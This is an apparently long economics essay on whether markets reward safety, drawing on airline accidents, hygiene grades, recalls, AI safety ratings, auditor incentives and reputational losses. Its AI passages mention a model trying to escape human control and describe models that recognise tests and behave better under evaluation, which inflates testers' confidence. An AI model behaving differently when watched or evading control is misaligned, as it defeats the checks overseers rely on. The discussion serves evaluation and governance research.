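Airlines are most tempted to cut safety spending when they are near bankruptcy. Suppose a failing airline is worth $10 million to its owners, and a crash would cost it $200 million. A cut that raises the chance of a crash by one percentage point adds $2 million to the expected cost of accidents. But the owners can lose only their $10 million, so the cut adds just $100,000 to their own expected loss, and they profit if it saves more than that. Savage adds that managers may simply hope to keep the airline operating until business improves. Healthier airlines can also be tempted, for example if they want to attract a buyer or show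 that a merger has saved money.

If airlines give in to this temptation, those with lower profits should have more accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found that they did. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin the year before, so that the cost of a crash could not distort the result. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. Rose controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected all airlines.

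At the accident rates of the early 1980s, an airline with a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher would have had 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link between profits and accidents was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. This counts against the explanation that some airlines have managers who are good at both profits and safety.

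There were too few accidents to be sure that the effect was larger among smaller airlines, so Rose also looked at less serious incidents at 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986. Among the smaller airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4–8% fewer reported incidents. The largest airlines reported slightly more incidents when they were more profitable, although careful airlines may report more of their incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to pay for safety in bad years, or that regulators may watch them more closely.

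More recently, Stamolampros found in *Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance* that accidents and incidents at US airlines were strongly associated with most of the economic conditions examined, which included fuel prices and stock market volatility.

However, profit matters less than the industry's overall progress. In a version of Rose's model with a steady trend, the accident rate falls by about 7% a year for reasons that all airlines share. So a large improvement in an airline's profits reduced accidents by about as much as one year of general progress. Better technology and regulation contributed to that progress, and public fear of flying may have too.

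### Inspectors, investigators and shared data

The US government has regulated airline safety since long before airlines were free to set their own fares. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) explains that a 1938 law gave federal agencies control over fares and routes and oversight of safety. The safety rules came to include certification, the official approval of new aircraft designs. In 1978, Congress ended the controls on domestic fares and routes but kept the safety rules.

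Deregulation in 1978 forced US airlines to compete much harder on price, which makes it a useful test of whether competition causes a race to the bottom on safety. Rose found no increase in accident risk afterward. Price competition does not have to make a product more dangerous, at least when a regulator enforces minimum safety standards.

Regulators and manufacturers also learned from crashes. Investigators reconstructed each accident to look for its causes, and the industry then changed its equipment or procedures. Higgins gives the example of pilots who forgot to lower the landing gear. Planes now have a system that warns them.

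By the 1990s, this method was no longer enough to keep the public's confidence. US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents between July 1994 and January 1997 that killed 841 people. A White House commission set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal accidents by 80% within ten years. In 1997, airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue that goal.

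Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described CAST's method in AeroSafety World (2007). CAST began with the three deadliest kinds of accident. For crashes in which pilots fly a working plane into the ground, a team of analysts studied ten detailed accident reports from several countries and listed 106 possible remedies. A second team assessed which would work, what they would cost and how soon airlines could adopt them, then cut the list to eight projects. CAST later repeated the process for other dangers. By October 2007, it had completed 40 of its 65 projects.

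Higgins says that CAST decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety and would share their safety data openly. Matthews describes more restrictive rules, under which members spoke in confidence and nobody could pass on sensitive data without its owner's permission. Joining was voluntary, but each member sent senior officials with the authority to commit it to action.

CAST estimated that its work had removed 73% of the risk of fatal accidents by 2007. It based this figure on estimates of how much each project would have reduced the risk of past accidents. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that fatality risk fell 83% from 1998 to 2008. Neither figure shows how much of the improvement would have happened without CAST, which began after an unusually bad run of crashes.

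Matthews puts the projects' cost at $540 million over 13 years and the savings from fewer accidents at more than $670 million a year. He concludes that "safety really is good for business." If he is right, airlines had a financial reason to make these improvements earlier. One likely reason they didn't is that a single airline has too few crashes to learn from. Another is that many of the remedies needed manufacturers, pilots and air traffic controllers to make changes at the same time.

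Although this system is voluntary, FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and they can watch an airline more closely if it hasn't. But the FAA tries not to punish honest mistakes. In advice published by NHTSA (2016), the US car safety regulator, the FAA explains that it doesn't want operators to hide mistakes for fear of punishment. Higgins makes the same point about pilots and other staff, who can report problems anonymously.

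### Why airlines don't advertise safety

Airlines avoided direct comparisons long before CAST. The historian Richard Popp found that they followed unwritten advertising rules by the 1930s, according to *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026). Their advertisements did not show mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might make people think of a crash.

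Linshi (2015) gives a somewhat different account in *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads*, writing that airlines often mentioned safety in the 1920s and 1930s to win over nervous travellers. Both accounts can be true, since an advertisement can call flying safe without showing anything frightening. Linshi dates the end of such claims to 1988, when Pan Am was advertising its safety and security and a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

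An airline that advertises its safety loses credibility if it then has a crash. An American Airlines spokesman said in the Holmes Report's *Fear of Flying* (1989), "What you do about safety is you do it; you don't talk about it." Savage adds that such advertising may put people off flying altogether, which would hurt the safer airline too.

The same fear gives airlines a reason to help each other. Suppose an industry has ten airlines of equal size, and a crash costs the airline responsible $20 million in lost business and each of the other nine $4 million. Together they lose $56 million, so all ten can benefit from sharing what they know or supporting a regulator that can discipline the most careless airline. Savage's evidence from Taiwan, where rivals also lost passengers after a crash, fits this explanation, but other studies differ on how much rivals lose.

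Collective reputation is still a weak substitute for regulation. If the crash killed 150 people and we value each life at $10 million, society would lose $1.5 billion, and the industry would bear less than 4% of that. Each airline would also prefer that the others pay to protect the industry's reputation. Marginal Revolution's *Do airlines favor socially optimal flight resumption times?*, written when volcanic ash had grounded flights in 2010, suggests that airlines would want to resume flying too soon. A grounded airline earns nothing and eventually fails, while most of the reputational benefit of avoiding a crash probably goes to the industry as a whole. The post presents this as an intuition and gives no data. An AI developer that holds back a finished model faces a similar choice.

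Unlike airlines, Anthropic presents itself as safer than its competitors. Gioino describes an Anthropic television advertisement that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. She argues that this marketing reassures engineers and business customers but makes the general public think that all AI is dangerous, including Anthropic's. Surveys show that many Americans distrust AI, but not that Anthropic's warnings caused the distrust. People may have other reasons, such as fear of losing their jobs.

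### How far AI resembles aviation

Aviation gives some reason for optimism about AI because it became very safe while companies competed fiercely. It gives much less reason to think that companies' desire to avoid accidents is enough to make a technology safe. Airlines wanted to avoid accidents in 1994 too, but that did not prevent the 13 crashes that followed. How far the optimism applies to AI depends on whether AI has the features that helped aviation become safer.

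Airlines have an incentive to prevent crashes partly because their customers and crew are on the plane. AI companies have a similar incentive to fix errors that hurt their own users, but most of the harm that Li and colleagues counted fell on people who had not used the system.

Plane crashes are hard to hide, and investigators nearly always know which airline was flying and who built the aircraft. Harm from AI is often gradual or hard to trace to one model. When a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can keep records like those from a flight recorder, though outsiders may not be able to see them.

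Aviation had many failures to learn from. Higgins counts about 185,000 deaths in more than 89,000 accidents since powered flight began. Safety analysts now learn mostly from flights that land safely. In Rose's data for the 1980s, there were about 29 reported incidents for every accident. Modern aircraft also record thousands of measurements on every flight. An approach that is too fast can be a sign of a future crash even if the plane lands without damage.

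AI developers have plenty of ordinary errors to study, so it is reasonable to expect LeCun's iterative refinement to work for hallucinations and bad advice. He accepts that getting AI slightly wrong "may hurt some people." If Anyone Builds It replies that with AI far more capable than people, "humanity only gets one real shot." Much of the disagreement is about whether small failures give enough warning of large ones. A weak model that tries to escape human control and fails could be the equivalent of a bad approach that ends in a safe landing. But a stronger model might fail in ways no weaker model could, which would make the earlier records of little use.

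Regulators can also keep a plane on the ground, as they did with the 737 MAX. The United States does not require a certificate like an aircraft's before a company releases an AI model. A model that runs on its developer's own computers is easier to withdraw than a fleet is to ground, because the developer can switch it off within minutes. But once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy.

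Higgins thinks AI companies work on safety mostly on their own and react to mistakes after they happen, as early airlines did. He proposes an AI version of CAST and a button for users to report a dangerous answer to both the company and a shared safety organisation. *Brief thoughts on data reporting and response for AI risk* suggests that companies could also report how often they receive various kinds of problematic requests.

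AI companies may find it harder than airlines to stop competing on safety. Airlines could share what they knew about crashes and still compete on fares, schedules and seats. An AI company competes on reliability, so it has a reason to keep some safety methods secret. It would lose less by sharing ways to prevent weapons misuse or loss of control, because few customers choose a model for those protections. An AI version of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) may therefore be easiest to start with the risks that customers give companies the least reason to reduce.

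## Whether buyers can tell a safer product from a less safe one

Airline passengers know that flying is safe but not which airline is safer, so an airline that spends more on safety can't charge them for it. George Akerlof showed in *The Market for Lemons* (1970) that this kind of ignorance can drive good products off the market, even if buyers would pay what those products cost.

Suppose half of all used cars are good and half are bad ones (lemons). The owner of a good car will sell it for $2,000, and buyers would pay up to $2,400 for it. The owner of a lemon will sell it for $1,000, and buyers would pay up to $1,200. If buyers can't tell the two apart, the average car is worth $1,800 to them, so they offer no more than that, and the owners of good cars don't sell. Buyers realise that only lemons are left and lower their offers to $1,200 or less. No good cars are sold, although each sale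 would have made the buyer and seller $400 better off in total.

With these prices, good cars stay on the market only if they make up at least two-thirds of it. Buyers then value the average car at $2,000 or more.

The market can disappear if there are many grades of quality. Suppose cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, and every car is worth 20% more to a buyer. At a price of $6,000, only owners of cars worth less than $6,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $3,000 to their owners on average, and so $3,600 to buyers, who refuse to pay $6,000. If the price drops to $3,600, owners of cars worth more than that won't sell either, and the average value falls again. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

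AI developers differ from Akerlof's car owners because they choose how safe to make their product. A careful developer that can't prove its care can drop the tests that customers never see and sell the same model at the same price, rather than leave the market. Buyers can also judge much of a model's performance for themselves, so the market for AI doesn't disappear.

### Why a safe seller would want to publish

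If a trustworthy safety test existed and cost nothing, sellers might publish their results even if no law required it. Suppose buyers would pay $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 for the models of five developers if they knew how safe each one was. Because they don't know, they offer every developer the average, $60. The two safest developers can get more by publishing their results, so they do. Buyers then offer the other three their average, $40, so the $60 developer publishes too. That lowers the offer to $30, so the $40 developer also publishes, and buyers can infer that the one remaining developer is the least safe.

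Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, trace this argument to two 1981 papers, one by Grossman and one by Milgrom. The argument assumes that buyers trust the test and notice which sellers haven't published their results. Cars and restaurants are examples of markets where someone other than the seller runs the test and publishes the results for everyone.

The US government began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, added a harder test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Many models did badly, and their makers strengthened them. In 2016, the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one did well enough for the top rating. The institute then started rating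 the passenger's side too.

Ratings can change how companies build cars, even though the institute can't force them to change anything. But makers mostly improved what the test measured, so a buyer who relied on the rating would have overestimated how well the car protected a passenger.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

The best-known study of published safety information is Jin and Leslie's, on restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers hadn't seen the results.

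Jin and Leslie matched inspection scores from 1996 to 1998 with sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants. The law took effect at different times in different cities, which helped them separate the effect of the grades from other changes. They estimated that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue had no relation to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B.

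In some cities, restaurants received a card but could choose whether to display it. Their hygiene scores improved almost as much as those of restaurants that had to display theirs. This fits the argument that sellers will publish such information voluntarily, although Jin and Leslie warn that these restaurants may have expected display to become mandatory soon.

Higher scores don't necessarily mean cleaner kitchens, because inspectors may become more lenient once a bad grade costs a restaurant money. To check, Jin and Leslie counted hospital admissions for food-related illness and concluded that the grade cards had reduced them by 20%. Officials and commentators around the world then cited this finding when they proposed their own grading schemes.

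Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, dispute the 20% figure. They extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck Southern California a few years before the grades were introduced. Admissions were falling across the region as the outbreak ended. When they applied Jin and Leslie's method to the neighbouring counties, which had not changed their grading, they found almost the same apparent effect.

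They also found that the statistical model wrongly assumed that admissions for food poisoning and for other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. In the corrected comparison, admissions for food-related illness fell by about 17% after the grades were introduced, both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall in Los Angeles is still evident when compared with central and Northern California. They accept that it is not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them.

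The reanalysis doesn't prove that the grades had no effect on health. In an earlier version of the paper, Ho and colleagues noted that the better methods can miss a substantial effect because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions. They also did not dispute the findings on scores and revenue. So there is decent evidence that customers responded to the grades and that restaurants got better scores. But nobody has shown convincingly that fewer people fell ill, which was the evidence that scores hadn't risen merely because inspectors became more lenient.

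The way safety information is presented also affects how buyers respond to it. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project in San Francisco in which researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores beside restaurants' reviews. Customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent alert on the worst-scoring restaurants reduced purchase intention by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive another.

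### When buyers learn only about failures

Customers can use grades to identify both good and bad restaurants, but a recall identifies only a product that failed, so buyers have to guess what it implies about other products.

In 2007, the US consumer safety regulator issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before. Most of the recalled toys contained too much lead, and almost all of those came from China. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman studied monthly sales of toys for infants and young children from 2005 to 2007 in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (2009). Shops remove recalled toys from their shelves, so any fall in sales of the remaining toys reflected what parents had come to believe about them.

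A manufacturer that recalled a certain type of toy sold about 30% less of that type at Christmas. Manufacturers that had recalled nothing also sold about 25% less at Christmas than in earlier years, apparently because of problems with the paint on other companies' toys. Companies with recalls did not lose extra sales on their other types of toy, and did better on those types than companies with no recalls. Freedman and colleagues suggest that parents may not have known which company made which toy, or that large companies spent money on repairing their reputations.

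The 25% figure is uncertain because toys go in and out of fashion. Freedman and colleagues had no ideal estimate of sales in a normal Christmas season, so some of the fall may have had other causes. A general slump in spending is an unlikely explanation, however, because book sales were flat that year and video game sales rose sharply. Freedman and colleagues also cite earlier studies of car recalls that found a similar pattern. Demand fell for the recalled model and for similar-sized cars from other makers, but not for the same maker's other cars.

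Parents could not test paint for lead in a shop, and a company that used safe paint had no recognised way to prove it, so the companies' collective reputation suffered, as happened after the Taiwanese air crashes. The same could happen in AI if customers blamed a failure on something all developers do, such as training models on text from the internet. A careful developer would then need evidence from before the accident that its own model was different.

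### What a buyer of AI can check

For failures too rare to show up in a trial, a company choosing an AI model depends on what others publish.

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, a document that describes the tests they ran and what they found. A card can cover dangerous abilities, misuse and errors at length, and outsiders can criticise what it reports. But the developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the summary, so a card alone doesn't verify that the model is safe. Buyers also can't simply compare two developers' results, because the developers may test for the same danger in different ways.

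Outside evaluators are better able to tell which products are safer. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR test some leading models, sometimes before release. However, they usually need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model thoroughly. Much of their work concerns severe dangers, such as models helping with cyberattacks, and is of little use for predicting whether a chatbot will give a bank's customers bad advice.

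The nearest thing to a hygiene grade is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. It publishes the index twice a year because it thinks competition may reward profit over safety, and it hopes that comparing companies will create "reputational pressure." For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts used public documents and a voluntary company survey to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas.

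| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

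The industry was weakest on existential safety, which concerns the control of AI that may become far more powerful. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause if their models approached certain dangers. A buyer who had relied on last year's promise would not learn of the change by using the product.

The overall grade can mislead a buyer who cares most about one kind of risk. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall but below both on current harms, which probably matter more to a company setting up a customer service chatbot. Letter grades also make small gaps look large. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 on the American scale that the index follows, where a C+ starts at 2.3.

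The AI Safety Index rates companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the index's scores don't certify how safely any individual model performs in use. Much of a company's grade comes from documents about how it is run, whereas a restaurant's grade comes from an inspection of its kitchen.

NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that four companies did not answer the institute's survey: Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. They finished in the last four places. We would expect this if only the worst sellers stay silent, but their silence may itself have lowered their grades by giving the reviewers less evidence of good practice. Mistral, which lets anyone download and modify its models, objected that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing AI.

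### When rankings disagree

In August 2026, Cybernews, a website about online security, published a very different list, which ranked hundreds of AI companies by trustworthiness. Business Today reported that Google came first, followed by Krisp and Fireflies, which make tools for recording and summarising meetings. OpenAI came 22nd, Anthropic 70th, Meta 78th and DeepSeek 283rd.

Cybernews scored companies on data privacy, transparency, security and public perception. These criteria matter to a customer about to upload confidential files, but they have little to do with whether a model would help someone build a weapon. That risk barely applies to a company that makes a note-taking tool. Public perception is an especially odd criterion for a safety rating, because buyers consult a rating to find out whether a company's reputation is deserved.

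The two rankings disagree less than Anthropic's 70th place suggests. Of the five companies they share, Business Today's report and the index both rank OpenAI second, Meta fourth and DeepSeek last. They differ on whether Google or Anthropic comes first. But many business buyers are choosing between those two, and each company can quote the ranking it prefers. A restaurant in Los Angeles couldn't do this, because the county issued it a single grade in a standard format.

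Few people read the methodology that would let them weigh the two lists by what each measures, and "safety" and "trust" sound alike. If competing ratings confuse buyers enough, buyers will pay the safest developer no more than the average one, as in Akerlof's market.

### Why an AI model is harder to rate than a car

Cars are sold with the same structure that was crash-tested, but a developer can change an AI model after testing, and customers may not notice. Businesses also change the model when they add their own instructions and data or connect it to email and payment systems. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once it can send money, so a grade for the model alone can't cover every product built on it.

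Safety tests lose value once their questions are public, because the questions can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then score well without being safer. Developers can also train for a well-known test, much as some carmakers strengthened only the driver's side when a crash test covered only that side. Keeping the questions secret helps, but then buyers can't check the test and have to trust the tester.

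It takes many tests to show that failures are rare. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester must run about 30,000 trials without seeing a failure. If the developer updates the model every month, the tester has to repeat the trials every month. The result also applies only to requests like the ones in the test, and a criminal will look for other kinds.

The hardest problem is that a product may behave better under test than in ordinary use. Volkswagen's emissions software detected laboratory tests and reduced the car's pollution during them. An AI model might also behave better under test, even if nobody at the company intended it, because test questions often look artificial. Researchers have found that the written reasoning some models produce before an answer includes statements that the situation is probably a test.

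Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 real uses, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only 3,000 of the 30,000 trials then measure how it behaves in real use. The chance of seeing no failures is about 74%, compared with 5% for an equally dangerous model that can't recognise tests. A buyer who treats all 30,000 trials as informative would therefore be too confident that the model is safe.

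Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic or by studying how a model behaves in actual use. Developers have far more information about actual use than outsiders do, so an independent check requires access that an ordinary customer can't demand.

### Who pays the auditor

Buyers who can't judge safety could hire or trust an expert who can, but they can't easily tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. This makes the audit a credence good too, so whoever pays the auditor has a large influence on how thoroughly the auditor checks.

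*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this for a system in which governments license private regulators and every AI developer has to use one. These regulators are in effect auditors who can impose penalties. Each auditor decides whether to be thorough, which costs more. Developers see how thorough the auditor is, then decide whether to be safe. The government pays the auditors but can't directly observe their quality.

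Paying auditors a flat fee gives them no reason to be thorough, since a superficial auditor collects the same fee and has lower costs. A bounty for each unsafe developer caught also fails, even though only a good auditor would earn it. Developers facing a thorough auditor behave safely, so the auditor catches nobody and earns nothing to cover its costs. Auditors then learn to be superficial, and developers go back to cutting safety.

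Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors whether or not they catch anyone, and taking the payment back if they miss unsafe behaviour that later comes to light. In their main example, the government offers 1.2 units. A thorough audit costs 1 unit more than a superficial one and catches 60% of unsafe developers, while a superficial audit catches none.

| Payment scheme | Thorough auditor | Superficial auditor |
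|---|---|---|
| Bounty for catching unsafe developers | −1 | 0 |
| Payment withdrawn after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

Raising the bounty doesn't help, because a thorough auditor still has no one to catch. Under the second scheme, any payment above 1 unit makes it worthwhile to be thorough.

In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 developers, almost every auditor was superficial under the bounty. With payments that the government could withdraw, many, but not all, auditors became thorough where society had most to gain from thorough auditing. If developers cut safety no matter who audits them, thorough auditors lose money under either scheme at this level of pay, so good auditing can be slow to spread. And if auditors catch too much, developers become cautious even where the risk is too small to justify the delay.

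The proposal depends on the government discovering what the auditor missed. This is realistic for failures that eventually become public, such as a chatbot leaking customers' data. The proposal works badly for dangers that may stay hidden for years, and it cannot work for a catastrophe that leaves no one to take the money back.

The model also assumes that the government pays the auditors. A developer that hires its own auditor pays something closer to the flat fee, and it can choose the auditor most likely to approve. Auditors also have reputations, and one that approved a disastrous AI model might lose its clients. But those clients are developers, who will value a strict auditor only if buyers know which auditors are strict. Bova and colleagues compare complacent AI auditors to the credit rating agencies that failed to notice new risks in the products they rated before the financial crisis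 of 2007–08.

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that audits could help developers sell more, because uncertainty about risk is a major obstacle to businesses adopting AI. Customers' purchasing rules, investors' checks and insurers' conditions would add to the demand for audits. This is plausible for failures that cost the customer money. A bank, for example, has good reason to want an honest audit of a system that will talk to its customers.

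The bank has much less reason to pay for an audit of whether the same model could help a stranger attack a power grid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore expects markets to spread auditing but treats a legal duty to be audited as a backup, in case demand is too weak because prices leave out harm to others. It also warns that such a duty could burden developers without making anyone much safer. Governments could instead require audits of the AI they buy. This would give auditors steady work, but it wouldn't cover developers that don't sell to governments.

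## Whether firms pay when the people harmed are not their customers

Customers who won't pay in advance to protect strangers might still leave a company that has harmed strangers. If they do, an AI developer has a commercial reason to prevent deepfakes that hurt other people, as well as hallucinations that mislead its own customers. Economists have tested this by comparing what companies lose after harming their customers with what they lose after harming other people.

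### Separating lost trust from the legal bill

An event study measures the whole fall in a company's value, so to find out how much of it came from damaged trust, researchers subtract everything the company has to pay:

reputational loss = fall in share value − fines − damages − clean-up costs

Suppose a leak at a chemical company worth $10 billion makes its shares fall 3% more than expected from the overall market's movement, a loss of $300 million. The company pays a $40 million fine, $60 million in damages and $100 million to clean up. The remaining $100 million, a third of the fall, is the reputational loss.

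This remainder can be wrong because shares fall on the day of the news, while the company's legal costs may not be known for years. If investors expected the company to pay $280 million and it paid $200 million, then $80 million of the supposed reputational loss was legal costs that investors expected but the company never paid. The remainder also includes any profit from the bad practice that the company now has to give up.

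### Polluters

Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, explain why a company that pollutes might lose little trust. If an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer, it harms people who fish downstream, who are not its customers. Its customers could punish it, but the dumping hasn't made its product any worse.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' shares fell significantly, but only by about as much as the legal penalties. They concluded that the law is the main deterrent for polluters.

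According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* examined 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and found that shares fell by 1.69% on average when the press first reported an allegation. In the 148 cases where the researchers also knew the penalties, the average share loss was 0.62% of the company's value, while legal penalties averaged 2.26%. After the researchers excluded cases that first became public at settlement, about a fifth of the share loss remained as a reputational penalty, but this was not distinguishable from zero.

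Shares also fell further when the eventual fine or damages award was larger, but the type of harm made no difference, so investors seem to have been forecasting what a court would order.

By contrast, lost reputation made up over 90% of the penalty for companies that committed private frauds, according to a 1993 study by Karpoff and Lott that Lott and colleagues cite. In Karpoff, Lee and Martin's *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), lost reputation accounted for two-thirds of the fall in value when companies had misled investors by misreporting their accounts, and was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty.

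*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the pollution study with the original data and then with newer cases. Share losses were smaller in the newer cases and the reputational part was still insignificant, even though the original study ended before social media and before many investors paid attention to companies' environmental records.

If the law is the main deterrent, companies need some idea of what breaking it will cost them. In 283 pollution cases from 1980 to 1991, Lott and colleagues found an average fine or damages award of $9.43 million but a median of only $600,000. They could explain very little of the variation, and larger companies did not pay significantly more. A company deciding how much to spend on preventing pollution would have struggled to estimate the penalty.

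### Mis-sold products and money laundering

Britain offered a cleaner test because investors knew, on the day a firm's shares moved, how much it owed for its misconduct. Before about 2011, British financial regulators usually said nothing about an investigation until it was over. They then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation together, and private lawsuits rarely followed.

In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), Armour, Mayer and Polo began with 341 announcements. They dropped those about individuals and unlisted companies, then cases with leaks, unclear compensation or other news that could have moved the shares. In 26 of the remaining 40 cases, the company had harmed customers or investors. For example, Abbey Life, a subsidiary of Lloyds, had mis-sold mortgage endowment policies and had to pay a £1 million fine and £140 million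 in compensation. The other 14 involved harm to third parties. Royal Bank of Scotland, for instance, paid £750,000 for breaking anti-money-laundering rules.

The table gives the averages as a percentage of each company's market value.

| | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share value over three days | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fine and compensation | 0.31 | 0.19 |
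| Change after subtracting the payments | −2.31 | +0.43 |

Armour and colleagues found that companies that harmed customers or investors suffered reputational losses far larger than the sums they paid, but detected no such loss for companies that harmed third parties. Across all 40 cases, reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines. The averages imply a ratio of about five if compensation is included.

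The margins of error are wide. For harm to customers or investors, the t-statistic implies a range from a loss of nearly 5% to roughly zero, although a test that gives less weight to extreme cases found a clear loss. For harm to third parties, the range runs from a loss of about 1.8% to a gain of about 2.7%, so the study could have missed a modest penalty. The difference between the two groups' share price reactions was statistically significant, but the gap in reputational losses shrank from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points after Armour and colleagues controlled for company size, industry, payment size and whether the announcement came after mid-2007.

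Armour and colleagues also found that companies that had clearly made money from their misconduct, such as by mis-selling, lost no more than those that had merely executed orders late or failed to protect customers' data. This suggests that the losses were not just profits that the companies had to give up.

A bigger problem for applying the result elsewhere is that the harm to third parties was abstract. Half of the 14 cases were failures to report transactions properly, and few people would boycott a bank over its transaction reports, even if someone was harmed. The study is good evidence that investors ignore technical breaches that don't affect a company's customers, but it provides little evidence about how they would react to an identifiable victim in the news.

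Even so, the difference matters for deterrence. Suppose a company worth $10 billion is considering a practice that would earn it $20 million, and regulators have a one-in-five chance of catching it. At the British averages, if the practice harms customers, getting caught would cost the company $262 million. That is an expected loss of about $52 million, so the practice would lose money on average. If the practice harms outsiders and the company pays only the fine, getting caught would cost it $19 million. The expected loss is then about $4 million, so the practice would still be profitable on average.

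A column on the study for VoxEU, a website where economists summarise research, concludes that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties. In the 40 cases, the average fine for such harm was 0.19% of the company's value, only slightly higher than the 0.13% for harm to customers or investors. The column adds that banks later received far larger penalties for misconduct in currency markets and in setting LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate.

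### Data breaches

When criminals steal a company's customer records, the people harmed are its customers. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) examines how companies' share prices changed after such attacks. In 118 attacks on US companies in which customers' financial information was lost, such as card or social security numbers, shares fell by 1.09% over three days. In 47 attacks that exposed only other personal data, shares fell by 0.23%, which could easily be chance.

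So it may not be enough for the victims to be customers; they may also have to lose something that matters to them financially. However, the gap between the two groups was not statistically significant over three days and was only weakly significant over five. It became clearer when Kamiya and colleagues controlled for differences between the companies.

They also estimated that more than 90% of the lost value went beyond investigation costs, legal penalties and other direct expenses. But they calculated this only for attacks after which the share price fell. Share prices also rise and fall by chance, so leaving out the rises makes the typical loss look bigger than it was.

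Some of the damage lasted for years. Kamiya and colleagues compared the companies that lost financial information with similar companies for three years before and after the attack. Sales growth was 3.2 percentage points lower after an attack, a weakly significant result that came mostly from large companies and retailers. Credit ratings were about a third of a notch lower in the year of the attack and three-quarters of a notch lower two years later. The lower ratings are part of the reputational penalty if lenders trusted the companies less. But a 2018 version of the research, *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, found that the companies also borrowed more after an attack, which alone could have lowered their ratings.

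The American retailer Target is the best-known example. In late 2013, attackers took the personal information of about 70 million of its customers. Target's shares fell by 2.2%, or $890 million, on the day it announced the breach. It spent $100 million on better systems and reported $292 million in other costs. Its operating profit over the next four quarters was $1.59 billion lower than over the previous four, although a retailer's profits can fall for many reasons.

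There are signs that these losses make companies more careful. After an attack, boards were 19 percentage points more likely to monitor risk across the company, and bonuses became a smaller part of chief executives' pay. Companies whose boards had already attended to risk lost less when an attack succeeded, so investors may give some credit for care taken in advance. But shares in other companies in the same industry also fell, by 0.37% on average over three days, so rivals shared some of the damage, as they did after the air crashes in Taiwan.

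An AI company that leaked its users' private conversations could expect a similar reaction, especially if the leak exposed business secrets or payment details. The evidence on breaches gives much less reason to expect that reaction when a criminal uses the company's model to steal from someone who has never used it.

### BP's petrol stations

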